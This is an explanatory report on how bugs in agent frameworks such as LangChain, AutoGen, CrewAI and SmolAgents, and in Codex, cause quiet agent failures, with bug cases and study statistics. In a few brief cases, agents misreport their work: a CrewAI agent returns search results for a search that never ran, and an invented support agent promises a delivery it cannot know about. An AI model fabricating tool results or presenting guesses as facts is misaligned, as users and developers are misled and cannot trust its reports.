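# Bugs in Agent Orchestration Frameworks as a Hidden Source of Agent Failures

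## What an agent framework does and why its faults are hard to see

An agent framework is a software library that turns a large language model into an agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as writing text. By itself, a model only takes in text and produces more text. The framework keeps the conversation history, gives the model a list of functions it may use (its "tools"), runs the ones it calls, and returns the results to the model. Developers use a framework so that they don't have to rewrite this code for every product. The frameworks below are all open source, so anyone can read the code, report a bug or propose a fix.

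LangChain, the company behind two of these frameworks, describes an agent as "Agent = Model + Harness". The harness is the code around the model, whether it comes from a framework or from a finished product such as a coding assistant. A defect in the harness can make an agent lose information or give a wrong answer. But users read only what the model wrote, so they are likely to blame the model.

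### Seven frameworks

LangChain offers a ready-made agent loop and connections to many models and tools. The loop runs on LangGraph, a lower-level library from the same company that lets developers define the work as a graph. Each node is a step, the edges determine which step can follow, and all the nodes share one state. LangChain recommends LangGraph to people who need explicit control over that state.

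CrewAI arranges agents with different roles into teams called "crews". The program around them, called a "flow", holds the data and controls when each crew starts work. SmolAgents is a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its main type of agent acts by writing snippets of Python code, which the library executes. The library is deliberately small, with about a thousand lines of agent logic according to Hugging Face's *smolagents*.

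The other three belong to Microsoft. Microsoft Research's *AutoGen* (2025) presents AutoGen as a framework for agents that collaborate in teams, with or without human oversight. Semantic Kernel is a development kit for adding models to existing C#, Python or Java programs, and Microsoft aims it at large companies. Microsoft Agent Framework, written by the same teams, succeeds both. According to Microsoft, it combines AutoGen's simple way of defining agents with Semantic Kernel's state management and monitoring. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 in April.

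Applications that run on the two older frameworks will still need repairs, and it is a little unclear who will supply them. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* reported that Microsoft promised continued bug fixes and security patches for both, but the project's front page, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, now describes AutoGen as "community managed going forward".

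### One turn of an agent

A turn is everything that happens between a user's request and the agent's reply. The sequence of steps in a turn is much the same in all these libraries. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it in unusual detail for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex is a finished product, not a framework, but its harness does the same job.

First the application passes the request to the framework, usually with some settings and an identifier for the conversation. LangChain, for example, uses a thread ID to find the stored history. The application's author wrote this code and can see all of it. But the author can't see whether the framework acts on every setting, because a setting with no effect may not produce an error.

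Next the framework assembles the context, which is everything the model receives at this step. In Codex, the user's message comes after general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to, further instructions from configuration files, and the current working folder. OpenAI's server then arranges these pieces into the final prompt. So the author writes fragments, and other people's code combines them in two places, the framework and the server. The author doesn't see the assembled version without recording the outgoing request.

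Bolin mentions a bug at this step. An early version of Codex's support for external tools listed the tools in an inconsistent order. The provider can reuse earlier computation only when a prompt begins exactly as the previous one did, so the changing order made requests more expensive. Someone who looked only at the agent's answers would not have noticed the problem.

The model now produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The response goes to the framework first, so a developer who asks only for the final reply never sees the raw response.

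The framework has to parse that response by looking up the function's name and converting the arguments into a form the function accepts. If parsing fails, some harnesses raise an exception, others return an error message to the model so that it can try again, and others continue with an empty value in place of an argument. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found all three behaviors in widely used agents. The agent's author notices an exception, but may not know about the other two behaviors, which the framework's developers chose.

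The author can observe the running of the tool better than any other step, because the function is often the author's own code and can keep its own log. If the tool ships with the framework, the author depends on whatever its developers decided to record.

The framework then stores the result in the session state, the data it keeps for this conversation between steps, and builds a new context from that state for the next query to the model. Because these are separate operations, a result can be stored but left out of the new context, for instance when the harness shortens a long history to fit the model's limit. Bolin calls this compaction. In Codex, it replaces the conversation with a smaller list of items meant to represent it. An author who inspects the stored messages sees what the framework kept, which may differ from what it sent to the model.

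Finally, the framework decides whether to query the model again, hand the task to another agent (delegation) or stop. For its own models, Anthropic recommends a loop that continues as long as the response gives "tool_use" as the reason for stopping. Any other reason ends the loop, including a finished answer, a refusal or a reply that hit its length limit. A framework that treated these all alike would present a cut-off reply as a complete answer. The opposite risk is a loop that doesn't end. LangChain's standard agent stops by default only after 9,999 steps, and the company advises a lower limit for agents in real use.

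The application's author gets the final message and can easily miss that there was a loop at all. One developer on LangChain's forum, eric-burel, in *Is create_agent formally producing a ReAct agent?*, had read the introductory documentation and still had to ask whether the loop was built in. (It is.)

Developers can see more if they want to. The agent that LangChain's *create_agent* builds returns the full list of messages, including tool results, for an application to inspect. Strands Agents, another framework, emits an event before and after every model call and tool run. Microsoft provides hooks at each stage of execution and is previewing a debugger that displays tool calls as they happen. But developers have to choose to use these features, which mostly run inside the framework and so can be affected by its bugs. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan,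 2026) cites an AutoGen bug in which the log entry for a model call left out the tools available to the model. A developer checking why the model hadn't used a certain tool would have been reading an incomplete log.

### Layers, faults and failures

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Concordia University in Montreal, examined fixed bugs in five of the seven frameworks (all but Semantic Kernel and Microsoft Agent Framework). To say where in a framework each bug sat, they divided the code into five layers:

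- Infrastructure keeps everything running. It contains the execution loop, the channels through which agents exchange messages, and the monitoring.
- Action connects the agent to the outside world through tools, code execution and delegation.
- Knowledge covers memory, stored state and the retrieval of documents.
- Intelligence is the code that deals with the model: prompts, adapters for different providers, and the parsers that turn a raw response into something usable.
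- Orchestration defines the agents and their tasks, and determines who acts next and when the work is over.

A single turn can pass through all five layers. Despite its name, the intelligence layer consists of ordinary code that translates between the framework and the model. The borders between layers are a matter of judgment. Delegation belongs to the action layer and choosing the next agent belongs to the orchestration layer, so when a task goes to the wrong agent, the defect could be in either.

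The same researchers distinguish three levels of problems. A framework-level bug is a defect in the framework's own source code, present however capable the model is. An application-level bug is a mistake by the developer who builds on the framework, such as faulty logic or misuse of one of the framework's functions. A task-level failure occurs when all the code works as intended but the agent still misses its goal, for example because the model made something up. The framework's maintainers have to fix the first and the application's developer the second, while the third may need a better model or a clearer task.

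Real cases don't always fit this scheme. Chen and colleagues study failures that appear only when a model produces a particular output and the harness handles it badly. Neither the model nor the harness looks broken when a developer examines it alone, and people who report these failures often disagree with the maintainers about which one to change.

Following standard usage in software engineering, Zhang and colleagues define a fault as a static defect in code or configuration, and a failure as incorrect behaviour that is visible from outside. A fault can sit in a program for months without causing a failure. For example, a fault in the code that shortens long histories has no effect until a conversation gets long enough to need shortening. The failure may also appear far from the fault, in another layer or several steps later. Bug reports describe failures, so a developer has to trace the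 failure back to the fault before repairing it.

### A lost tool result

An invented example shows how that search can go wrong. An online shop runs a support agent on an open-source framework. A customer asks where a parcel is. The model calls the order-lookup tool with the right order number, and the tool returns a structured record showing that the parcel is at customs and should arrive on the 14th. The framework's adapter for this model has a fault. It copies only plain text, so it turns the structured record into an empty result.

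The model now has a question and a tool call with an empty result. Its instructions include the shop's general delivery terms, so it politely tells the customer that the parcel is on its way and should arrive within five working days. The application checks that no exception occurred and that the reply contains text, then logs a success.

This is a silent error, a wrong result with no exception, warning or visible loop to reveal it. A week later the customer complains, and a developer goes through the records.

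| Record | What it contains | What a developer would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | Request completed, reply delivered | Nothing went wrong |
| The tool's own log | Right order number in, customs notice out | The tool works |
| Stored conversation | The customs notice, intact, followed by the wrong reply | The model ignored what it had in front of it |
| Request actually sent to the model | An empty tool result | The framework lost the notice |

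Most developers would stop at the third row and conclude that the model invented something, since models do this and the evidence appears to show it. Only the record in the fourth row shows the cause, and it has to be captured at the edge of the framework, after the last conversion, or it will repeat the third record's error.

A more careful model would have told the customer that the lookup came back empty, so the model is partly at fault. But no model could have mentioned customs, because that information never reached it. If the shop switched to a more careful model, the false promises would stop, but the framework would still lose the output of the next tool that returns a structured record.

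If the framework had removed the tool result altogether, the model's provider might have caught the fault. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires every tool result to come directly after its call, and the provider returns an error if a message's parts are in the wrong order. An empty result in the right place does not trigger this error.

Claude models sometimes return an empty reply after a tool has run, which looks like a fault in the model. According to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, a common cause is that the calling code adds text immediately after the tool results. The model picks up the pattern and ends its turn so the user can speak. To fix this, the developer has to change how the code arranges the messages.

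Sometimes the fault does start in the model. Chen and colleagues describe a CrewAI agent that returned what looked like web search results although the search tool had never run. To the user, that answer would look as plausible as the shop's. They point out that the evidence of a silent error may be in the tool log or the long trail of earlier steps, and that the final response alone is often not enough to identify one.

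### How a framework reaches its users

A framework's developers keep its source code in a public repository, usually on the website GitHub, where users also report bugs. They publish numbered releases to a package index, an online catalogue from which programmers install software. Python's main index is PyPI. Installing a release also installs its dependencies, the other packages it needs, and whatever those packages need in turn. Someone who installs LangChain for its agents gets LangGraph as well. SmolAgents can reach many companies' models through LiteLLM, a separate, optional package. An application can therefore contain a fault from a project its author has never heard of. CrewAI advertises on its PyPI page that it is independent of LangChain and other agent frameworks. A fix reaches an application only after the maintainers publish a release and the user installs it.

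Security flaws have a public announcement system. A CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an identifier for one known vulnerability, made up of a year and a number, that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. An advisory is a notice that describes which versions have the flaw, what an attacker could do with it and which release contains the fix, if one exists. Many advisories add a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Scanning tools check a project's packages against published advisories and warn the developer about any match. Ordinary bugs normally get no CVE, however much trouble they cause. The shop's lost customs notice would appear at best as an issue in the framework's repository, where a developer would have to look for it.

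## Individual bug reports: lost context, broken tool calls and misdirected delegation

"LangGraph 5700" means issue 5700 in LangGraph's GitHub repository. An issue usually begins with a user's account of what went wrong. Other users add their own experiences, and a maintainer or volunteer may attach a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The issues below show how a fault in a harness causes the failure a user notices.

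Most of the bug reports in this section come from frameworks, but two come from Codex, which is open source but is a finished agent rather than a framework. Its bugs are still informative because its developers, like framework developers, had to decide how to shorten long histories and what to tell a sub-agent. However, someone who builds on LangGraph can add a check to their own application, while a Codex user can mostly only inspect the chat history and the edited files.

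### Context and memory

Developers who build a large agent in LangGraph often put part of the work in a subgraph, a smaller graph that runs as one step of a bigger one. Both graphs need certain values that stay the same throughout a run, such as the user's ID and the database connection. LangChain calls these values "runtime context", and its *LangGraph v0.6* introduced a simpler way to supply them. The developer lists them in a small class, passes them to the graph once when the run starts, and reads them in any step through an object called the runtime. Runtime context is separate from the context that the framework assembles for the model, which may never see these values.

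A reply in the LangChain forum thread *Support passing runtime context in Send API* explains that these facts stay fixed during a run so that agents and subgraphs working at the same time all see the same values. Anything that changes belongs in the graph's state.

In LangGraph issue 5700, a subgraph could not read its parent's runtime context. The developer had given the user's ID to the parent graph and reasonably expected it to reach every step, but the subgraph's runtime didn't contain it. Zhang and colleagues, who list the issue under LangChain's name, traced the bug to a missing merge. In their simplified version of the code, LangGraph creates a new runtime from the values supplied in the current call without merging in the parent's context.

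The effect would have depended on the application. A step that read the ID directly would have stopped with an error, while one with a fallback, such as a default account or database, would have continued with the wrong one without warning.

The fix finds the parent's runtime and merges it with the subgraph's. According to LangChain's reference page for the function, *merge*, a value missing from one runtime comes from the other. A subgraph can therefore have its own settings and take the rest from its parent.

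A one-line check for the user's ID in the application code, at the start of the subgraph, could have detected this bug. Ordinary tests might well have missed it, because a developer who tests the subgraph alone passes the facts to it directly, and the subgraph then works.

Inheritance between graphs has continued to need fixes. LangChain's *langgraph==1.2.6* lists a fix for how a nested subgraph inherits its parent's checkpoint namespace, a label LangGraph uses to file saved state. Version 1.2.3, three releases earlier, had introduced the defect. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another fix to subgraph namespaces in version 1.2.21, released on November 12. These faults are different from 5700, but a developer who nests graphs has reason to test that feature after every upgrade.

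In AutoGen 6746, the framework kept information for too long. The developer had built a team with GraphFlow, AutoGen's component for workflows that follow a graph, and had set a termination condition, a rule for when the team should stop. The program then gave the team two tasks in a row. The first ran normally, but the second ended before any agent had done anything, and its result contained only the user's message and a stop message.

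GraphFlow keeps a queue of agents that are ready to start and, for each agent, a count of the steps that must finish first. After the first task, the queue was empty and the counts showed completed work, but the framework didn't reset them. When the second task arrived, GraphFlow found no agent to run and treated the work as finished.

The failure raised no exception, but application code could have caught it easily by checking that the result contained at least one message from an agent. This check doesn't require judging whether an answer is correct. The developer could also have avoided the problem by resetting the team between tasks.

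The repair made GraphFlow restore the counts, put the starting agents back in the queue and clear the old messages whenever a termination condition ended a run. It also added a test that runs several tasks in succession. But a termination condition, such as a limit of ten messages, can stop a team halfway through a job that the user wants to continue. According to Microsoft's notes for AutoGen 0.6.4, GraphFlow instead keeps its state after a termination condition so that the application can resume, and resets only when no agent is left to run.

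A later report by droideronline, *GraphFlow State Persistence Bug*, describes a workflow interrupted while one agent was handing over to the next. The saved state had no agent ready to start, although work remained. When resumed, the workflow stopped at once with the message "Digraph execution is complete". A user would have seen much the same thing in the earlier bug, 6746, where the workflow treated a new task, rather than an unfinished one, as finished.

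Developers who move to Microsoft Agent Framework still have to think about leftover state. Microsoft warns in its documentation that workflows built from the same executor objects (the parts that carry out the steps) share any data those objects hold, which could include another user's. It recommends a helper function that creates new objects for every workflow. The pull request *Python: Add workflow reset* (June 2026) adds an explicit reset so a program can reuse one workflow for unrelated jobs. Both measures work only if the developer knows to use them.

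Codex 5957 concerns compaction, the shortening of a long history. Chen and colleagues describe a user who asked Codex to work on a Java project and expected it to continue until the job was done. After Codex had edited several files, the harness automatically compacted the history and left out those edits. Codex then wrote a new plan and waited for the user, as if it had just started.

Codex's original implementation of compaction helps explain this failure. *feat: context compaction*, the change that introduced the feature, stops the model when the context becomes too large and asks it for a summary. The harness then starts a clean conversation with the summary and all the user's earlier messages. The new conversation therefore includes the user's requests word for word, but it includes the agent's work only if the summary mentions it. If the summary leaves that work out, the model receives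 a request to edit files with no sign that anyone has begun, so making a plan is a sensible response.

The edits were still on disk. *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a similar problem and reports that Codex could work out where it had stopped and resume correctly if asked to review the earlier work first. So the information was available to the agent, but nothing in the new context prompted it to look.

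OpenAI examined compaction as part of its investigation into complaints that Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. The Codex team changed the code to avoid summarizing summaries, and added a warning that advises users to keep conversations short and start new ones when possible. Both changes should help, but neither guarantees that the summary will include a particular edit.

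A user could have detected the failure in report 5957 only by comparing the new plan with the chat history or the changed files. But Codex edits files through its own tool, so the harness could add a list of changed files to the new conversation without relying on the model to keep track of them.

### Tool calls and results

Many applications stream a model's reply, receiving it in small pieces while the model is still generating it, so users can start reading sooner. But a tool call also arrives in pieces, and the framework has to join them before it can run the tool.

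LangChain 31511 reported that this joining failed with Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developer had connected the model to some tools and turned on streaming, which is a normal thing to do. Qwen3 gave the tool's name and the call's ID in the first piece and left both out of the later ones. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a call to a search tool:

| | Tool name | Call ID | Arguments |
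|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | search | 1 | `{"query":` |
| Second piece | none | none | `"test"}` |
| What the framework should produce | search | 1 | `{"query": "test"}` |

LangChain didn't recognize the second piece as a continuation of the first, so the application received fragments instead of one complete call. Neither fragment is valid JSON, the text format that tool arguments use. In the simplified example, the number that marks each piece's position also changes from 1 to 0, so it can't be used to match them.

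The fix makes LangChain treat a piece as a continuation when it has neither a name nor an ID and earlier pieces exist. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on pieces of different calls not getting mixed together.

A developer who had just switched to Qwen3 would probably have blamed Qwen3, because the same application worked with the previous model. That would have been partly fair, since the model's output lacked useful labels. But developers choose LangChain partly so that they can change models without handling such differences themselves. To find the cause, the developer could have sent the same request with streaming turned off. If the tool call then arrived intact, the model had written it correctly and the fault lay in joining the pieces. Checking in the application code that the arguments were valid JSON would also have detected the failure, but wouldn't have explained it.

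Streaming can also break when a server and its clients run different versions of LangChain's own software. LangChain warns in its changelog that older client libraries can't handle a newer type of event for tool calls in progress. With an old version of its React library, for example, a web page may stop updating. The version of `langchain-core` on the server determines which events the clients receive, and upgrading another LangChain package can automatically install a newer `langchain-core`. A developer could therefore break a web page by upgrading a package on the server, without touching the page's code. LangChain advises upgrading every client first.

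A tool can also stop working between calls. In AutoGen 6308, the framework closed its connection to a search service too early, and later tool calls failed. A test that called the tool only once could easily have passed. Zhang and colleagues cite this bug as an example of badly managed resources.

CrewAI 668 involved a built-in tool that agents use to ask each other questions. The developer had defined only the agents and their roles. The tool requires the name of the coworker to ask, but the model called it without one. CrewAI filled in `None`, Python's marker for an absent value, and ran the tool anyway. The tool then tried to check how the coworker's name began, which it couldn't do because there was no name.

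The user received only the error "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'startswith'". This made the failure easy to see, but the message didn't mention the coworker or the missing argument. A developer who searched their own program for `startswith` might have found nothing, because the line was inside CrewAI. Chen and colleagues note that workarounds in the discussion helped some users but failed for others.

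An obvious repair is to check the arguments before running the tool and tell the model if one is missing, and which, so that it can try again. Chen and colleagues found that merged fixes for bad tool arguments commonly add such a check. One of these fixes, in Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, rejects a request to read a file when the path is undefined. The check is harder to write when a tool's description states its requirements only in ordinary English, because the program has no exact rule to apply. An application developer could catch the raw Python error and show the user a more helpful message, but the agent would still not have asked its question.

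In LangChain 34925, tool calls disappeared from the chat history during serialization, the conversion of objects in memory into text or bytes. Applications serialize a conversation to save it and continue it later. If the saved version lacks the tool calls, the model may receive a history that has answers but not the steps that led to them. The user might not notice until the agent repeats a search or denies having done one.

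The maintainers advised moving to LangChain's newer memory features. This is easy in a new project, but the developer of an existing application has to change the code that saves conversations, and may also have old records that are already missing their tool calls.

This loss is easier to detect than most silent errors. A developer can save a conversation, load it again and compare the two versions. The conversation has to include a tool call, because one made up only of plain messages might survive intact. No model has to run, so the test gives the same result every time.

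### Delegation

A manager agent in SmolAgents delegates work to a team member much as it would call a tool, describing the work in an argument. The code expected this argument to be named `task`, but in SmolAgents 606, the framework's built-in instructions to the model listed `request` as the only argument it could use. The manager followed these instructions, so the delegation failed.

The developer had only created a manager with a team. The bug was a wrong word in a text file of instructions that ships with the framework, and the fix replaced that word. Switching to a model that follows instructions more closely might even have made the failure more consistent.

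Standard tools for checking Python code would not have found the mistake, because they treat the instructions as ordinary text. Application code could have detected that the team member never started, and a developer could have found the reason by reading the complete instructions alongside the tool's definition. SmolAgents' own tests could automatically compare the argument names in the instructions with those in the definition.

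In another SmolAgents bug, number 1097, some models kept planning instead of starting the work. The framework asked the model for a plan and then added it to the conversation as one of the model's own messages, with nothing to mark the end of planning. The fix adds a single user message after the plan, instructing the model to carry it out. A developer who tested only with unaffected models would not have noticed the bug.

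In SmolAgents 1481, the manager delegated a job as subtasks that ran in parallel, then gave its final answer before it had collected all the results. The user received an incomplete answer that could have looked finished. Zhang and colleagues classify this as an unexpected decision by an agent. They included only bugs that the framework's developers had fixed, so the fix was presumably a change to SmolAgents rather than a better model.

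An application that knows how many subtasks there are can guard against this by counting the results before it accepts an answer. Counting is harder when the manager decides how to divide the work, because the application then has to get the number of subtasks from the framework's records. It is safer for the harness to enforce the wait. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, when several agents are running, Codex waits for all the requested results and then returns one combined response.

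AutoGen bug report 6710 described a fault in how the framework chooses which agent acts next. A developer may want a loop in a workflow, for example a writer agent that sends a draft to a reviewer and gets it back for changes. AutoGen's workflow manager tracked these loops incorrectly. It never counted some earlier steps as complete, so the agents waiting for those steps could not start, and the workflow ended early.

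Both this bug and 6746 left AutoGen with no agent to run, which the framework treated as completion. But a queue can be empty because every agent has finished or because every remaining agent is stuck. A framework could check whether any agent is still waiting when the queue runs out, and raise an error if so. An application could check that each essential agent had contributed at least once, which would catch a workflow that stalled at the start but not one that skipped the reviewer's second review.

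In Codex 13491, by contrast, too many agents started. The main agent created a sub-agent with a setting that gives it a copy of the parent's conversation, which can save the parent from explaining the job at length. The harness added a handoff message telling the sub-agent to treat the next user message as its own task, but the copied conversation was about coordinating other agents. According to Chen and colleagues, the sub-agent ignored the handoff message, took over the parent's role and tried to create its own sub-agents, which could then do the same.

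The harness was only partly to blame, since the message it added was clear enough and the model disregarded it. But the harness had also given the model two conflicting accounts of its role, and the wrong one was much longer. *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints*, a later change to Codex by jif-oai, describes a closely related weakness in which a sub-agent that inherits its parent's history may see outdated or conflicting guidance before it reaches its own. The change adds separate starting instructions for main agents and sub-agents.

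OpenAI also documents a limit on delegation that applies however the model reads its instructions. By default, the main agent can create sub-agents, but those sub-agents can't create their own. OpenAI recommends keeping this limit unless a user specifically needs deeper delegation, and warns that raising it can lead to agents repeatedly creating others, which uses more time and money. The limit would stop the runaway delegation in bug report 13491, but it wouldn't make a confused sub-agent do its assigned task. A user might then see one idle or unhelpful agent instead of dozens.

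Copying a long history also uses a lot of a user's allowance, even when everything works. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user compared two machines. One started 360 sub-agents from a long conversation, and the other started 352 from a new session. The first used 2.6 times as much of the user's allowance. Another participant, who had asked Codex to examine its own source code, replied that sub-agents inherit the parent's retained conversation by default, apart from items such as reasoning and tool-call records. The comparison covered two machines on one night, so the exact ratio means little, but the explanation is plausible.

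The LangGraph subgraph in 5700 received too little context from its parent, while the Codex sub-agent received too much. A user's ID should normally reach every part of a run, but a parent's instructions about managing a team should stay with the parent. A framework that copies either everything or nothing will get one of these wrong.

### What a single report can establish

A bug report with a working fix can show that a failure mechanism exists. In SmolAgents 606, the old instructions contained the wrong argument name, which explains why delegation failed. The evidence is weaker when the failure also depends on what a model writes. Codex 13491 shows that a sub-agent can mistake its parent's history for its own instructions, but not how often this happens, and the rate might differ with another model.

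The number of reports doesn't show how often users encounter these bugs either. Users are likely to report a crash, but they may never notice a plausible wrong answer. Researchers also study only some of the reports. Zhang and colleagues needed issues with confirmed fixes, and Chen and colleagues needed issues with enough discussion to analyze. These criteria make the explanations of the bugs more reliable but the sample less representative of what users encounter.

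Estimating how often a bug occurs also requires knowing how many runs went well. OpenAI had that information for another problem Tibo describes, in which Codex sometimes changed language mid-sentence. The team traced this apparent quirk of the model to a bug in the software that restricts the model's output to a required format, and estimated that it had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI could make this estimate because the sessions ran through its own servers. The maintainers of an open-source framework usually can't, because their code runs on other people's computers and most of those people never contact them.

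## Counts of fixed bugs in five frameworks

Zhang and colleagues collected 409 fixed bugs from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents under one set of rules. They classified each bug by symptom, cause and layer, and recorded whether its fix came with a test. Estimating how common framework bugs are, and how often they go unnoticed, requires many reports collected this way.

### How the researchers chose the bugs

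They started with closed GitHub issues that were labeled "bug" and that maintainers had marked as completed. Then they looked for linked pull requests and kept up to 500 of the latest matching issues per framework. By their cutoff date, August 11, 2025, they had 820 candidates. More than half (419) came from LangChain, so they randomly sampled 100 of those to keep it from dominating.

The researchers read the remaining 501 issues by hand and kept an issue only if its pull request repaired the core framework. They excluded duplicates, reports that described several bugs at once, and fixes to side products such as CrewAI's command-line tool. Of the final 409 bugs, 146 came from AutoGen, 88 from LangChain, 81 from SmolAgents, 77 from CrewAI and 17 from LangGraph. They combine LangChain and LangGraph in their results because people often use the two together.

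These bugs are now at least 15 months old, and Microsoft has since released a successor to AutoGen, the framework that supplied the most.

Two of the researchers labeled the bugs independently in 11 batches and compared their labels after each one. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two people would get by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of bugs on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90% of bugs and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.5 divided by 0.6, or about 0.83. The researchers' average kappa was 0.68 in the first batch, 0.96 in the second and above 0.89 in every later one. So the categories were clear enough for two people to apply them consistently, though some other researchers chose different ones.

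### What users noticed

| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or error | 222 | 54% |
| Initialization failure | 47 | 11% |
| Unexpected output | 41 | 10% |
| Unexpected intermediate state | 29 | 7% |
| Unexpected execution sequence | 20 | 5% |
| User configuration ignored | 14 | 3% |
| Incomplete or incorrect trace | 12 | 3% |
| Performance anomaly | 9 | 2% |
| Others | 15 | 4% |

"Crash or error" means the framework threw an exception. In an initialization failure, the framework didn't start properly. Thirty of these 47 bugs were import errors, in which Python couldn't load a piece of code, often because a package was missing or had the wrong version. An unexpected intermediate state is a wrong value that a user spots in a log or debugger, usually without reporting a consequence.

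The bugs in the five frameworks have similar symptoms. Zhang and colleagues compared the symptoms on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), and every pair of frameworks scored between 0.76 and 0.86. Some bugs found in one framework also occur in another. But crashes and errors account for 69% of the SmolAgents bugs compared with 44% of the CrewAI bugs, and about half of all unexpected outputs came from LangChain and LangGraph.

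Three of the symptoms are new categories: unexpected execution sequence, ignored configuration and faulty traces. They all concern how an agent ran, so a test that checks only the final answer can miss them. In CrewAI 1463, an example of unexpected execution sequence, a workflow had several starting points and CrewAI failed to track some of the paths.

LangChain 32059 is a case of ignored configuration. A developer was using Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer, to produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software search text by meaning. The developer set `num_gpu=4` to use the graphics processor, but the setting had no effect and all the work ran on the CPU. The embeddings were presumably just as good, only slower to compute, so the developer could easily have blamed Ollama or the hardware.

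This kind of bug is easy to test for once someone knows about it. A LangChain test file on the website Supermodel Tools has a test that checks whether the embedding function passes on its options, including `num_gpu`. The test replaces the Ollama client with a stand-in, so it doesn't need a model or a graphics processor. It can show that LangChain passes the setting to Ollama, but not that Ollama uses it.

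One of the 12 trace bugs is AutoGen 6531, in which the log entry omitted the model's available tools, but the agent may have worked correctly.

AutoGen 6116 is harder to spot. An application can put a model's standing instructions in several system messages. When AutoGen sent more than one to a Gemini Flash model from Google, the model followed only the last. If a shop had put its refund rules in one system message and its preferred tone in the next, its agent would have followed the tone instructions but not the refund rules. The developer would probably have concluded that Gemini was bad at following instructions.

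The fix combines all the system messages into one. In the simplified code that Zhang and colleagues show, the fix applies only when the model's name begins with "gemini-". A company that gives the same model a custom name might therefore still have the bug.

In CrewAI 2647, a developer had set up a crew with models from a company other than OpenAI and turned on planning, an option that makes a model draw up a plan before the crew starts. CrewAI used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for the plan anyway, and its documentation didn't mention that planning required an OpenAI key. The developer got an authentication error. Another developer who already had an OpenAI key on their computer might have seen no error and not noticed that the planning requests were going to OpenAI.

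### How many bugs were hidden

Of the 409 recorded bugs, 269 (66%) had obvious symptoms, namely crashes, errors and initialization failures. Another 116 (28%) had symptoms that are easier to miss, involving unexpected output, intermediate state, execution sequence, ignored configuration or faulty traces. This rough division is based on Zhang and colleagues' figures but is not their own.

This grouping is crude. It includes workflows that stopped before any agent had done anything, which most users would notice. Conversely, a bug that raises an error can still be hard to trace. CrewAI's `startswith` error, for instance, didn't indicate that a coworker's name was missing.

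How the researchers sampled the bugs also affects the figure. The quiet share was 35% for LangChain and LangGraph, 29% for AutoGen, 27% for CrewAI and 20% for SmolAgents. If they had kept all the LangChain candidates instead of drawing 100, and the rest resembled those 100, the overall quiet share would have been about 31%. They aimed to build a set of categories, not to estimate how common each type of bug is.

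More seriously, as Zhang and colleagues concede, counts of fixed issues leave out silent and unreported failures. The true share of quiet bugs is therefore probably higher than 28%, but nobody can tell how much higher from these data.

A larger study seems to show that most bugs are hidden. In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,669 bug reports from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT, whether or not the bugs had been fixed. They compared symptoms in a random sample of 250 reports from each framework except MetaGPT, which had too few. "Incorrect functionality" accounted for 76% of the sampled reports and crashes for only 5.5%. They conclude that bugs in agent frameworks are often "silent semantic failures".

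Both studies cover AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain and LangGraph, so the software is unlikely to explain why one found 54% crashes and the other 5.5%. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Zhang and colleagues count any exception as a crash or error. Zhu and colleagues use "crash" only for a program that fails to start, stops unexpectedly or can't perform its core functions. They use "incorrect functionality" for any visible difference between what a framework should do and what it does. A tool call that fails with an error message while the program keeps running could therefore count as a crash or error in one study and incorrect functionality in the other. The annotators in the larger study also agreed less about symptoms than about anything else they labeled (kappa of 0.60).

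The samples also contain different kinds of reports. In the sample of Zhu and colleagues, misconfiguration caused 18.9% of the bugs and misuse of the framework's functions caused another 13.6%. Many of these problems may be the application developer's mistakes, whereas user misuse caused only 11 of the 409 fixed bugs (3%).

The 76% is therefore a poor measure of how many bugs are silent. Only two of the seven symptoms in Zhu and colleagues' study are defined as having no error message. One is a hang (1.7%), and the other is "unreported" (3.7%), where the framework accepts an input or a configuration change but doesn't react as it should. The smaller study has a similar symptom, ignored configuration, which made up 3.4% of its bugs. The two studies therefore roughly agree on how common this symptom is, and it is the silent symptom that they define most similarly.

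An older study, *A Characterization Study of Bugs in LLM Agent Workflow Orchestration Frameworks* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), offers a better comparison. It examined 1,026 bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack, using pull requests rather than users' reports, so it could include bugs that nobody had reported as an issue. Crashes made up 31.8%, incorrect functionality 30.7% and unexpected output 16.5%. In this study, "incorrect functionality" means that the program runs without crashing or hanging but doesn't do what it should, so it is fair to count these bugs as quiet. Together with unexpected output, they make up 47% of the total.

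LlamaIndex, which specializes in indexing and retrieving documents, raises this figure. It often kept running and returned wrong results, and 58% of its bugs were quiet. For LangChain alone the share was 39%, compared with 35% for LangChain and LangGraph in the newer study. These numbers are fairly close, given that the researchers used different sources and categories. For LangChain, at least, it seems that more than a third of the bugs found and fixed were quiet.

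### Bugs that agent builders run into

A developer whose agent fails also needs to know how likely the framework is to be at fault. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) studied failures from the developer's side, analyzing 1,268 posts and pieces of code from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face's forums. They excluded the frameworks' own GitHub repositories because they were interested in the agents people build with the frameworks.

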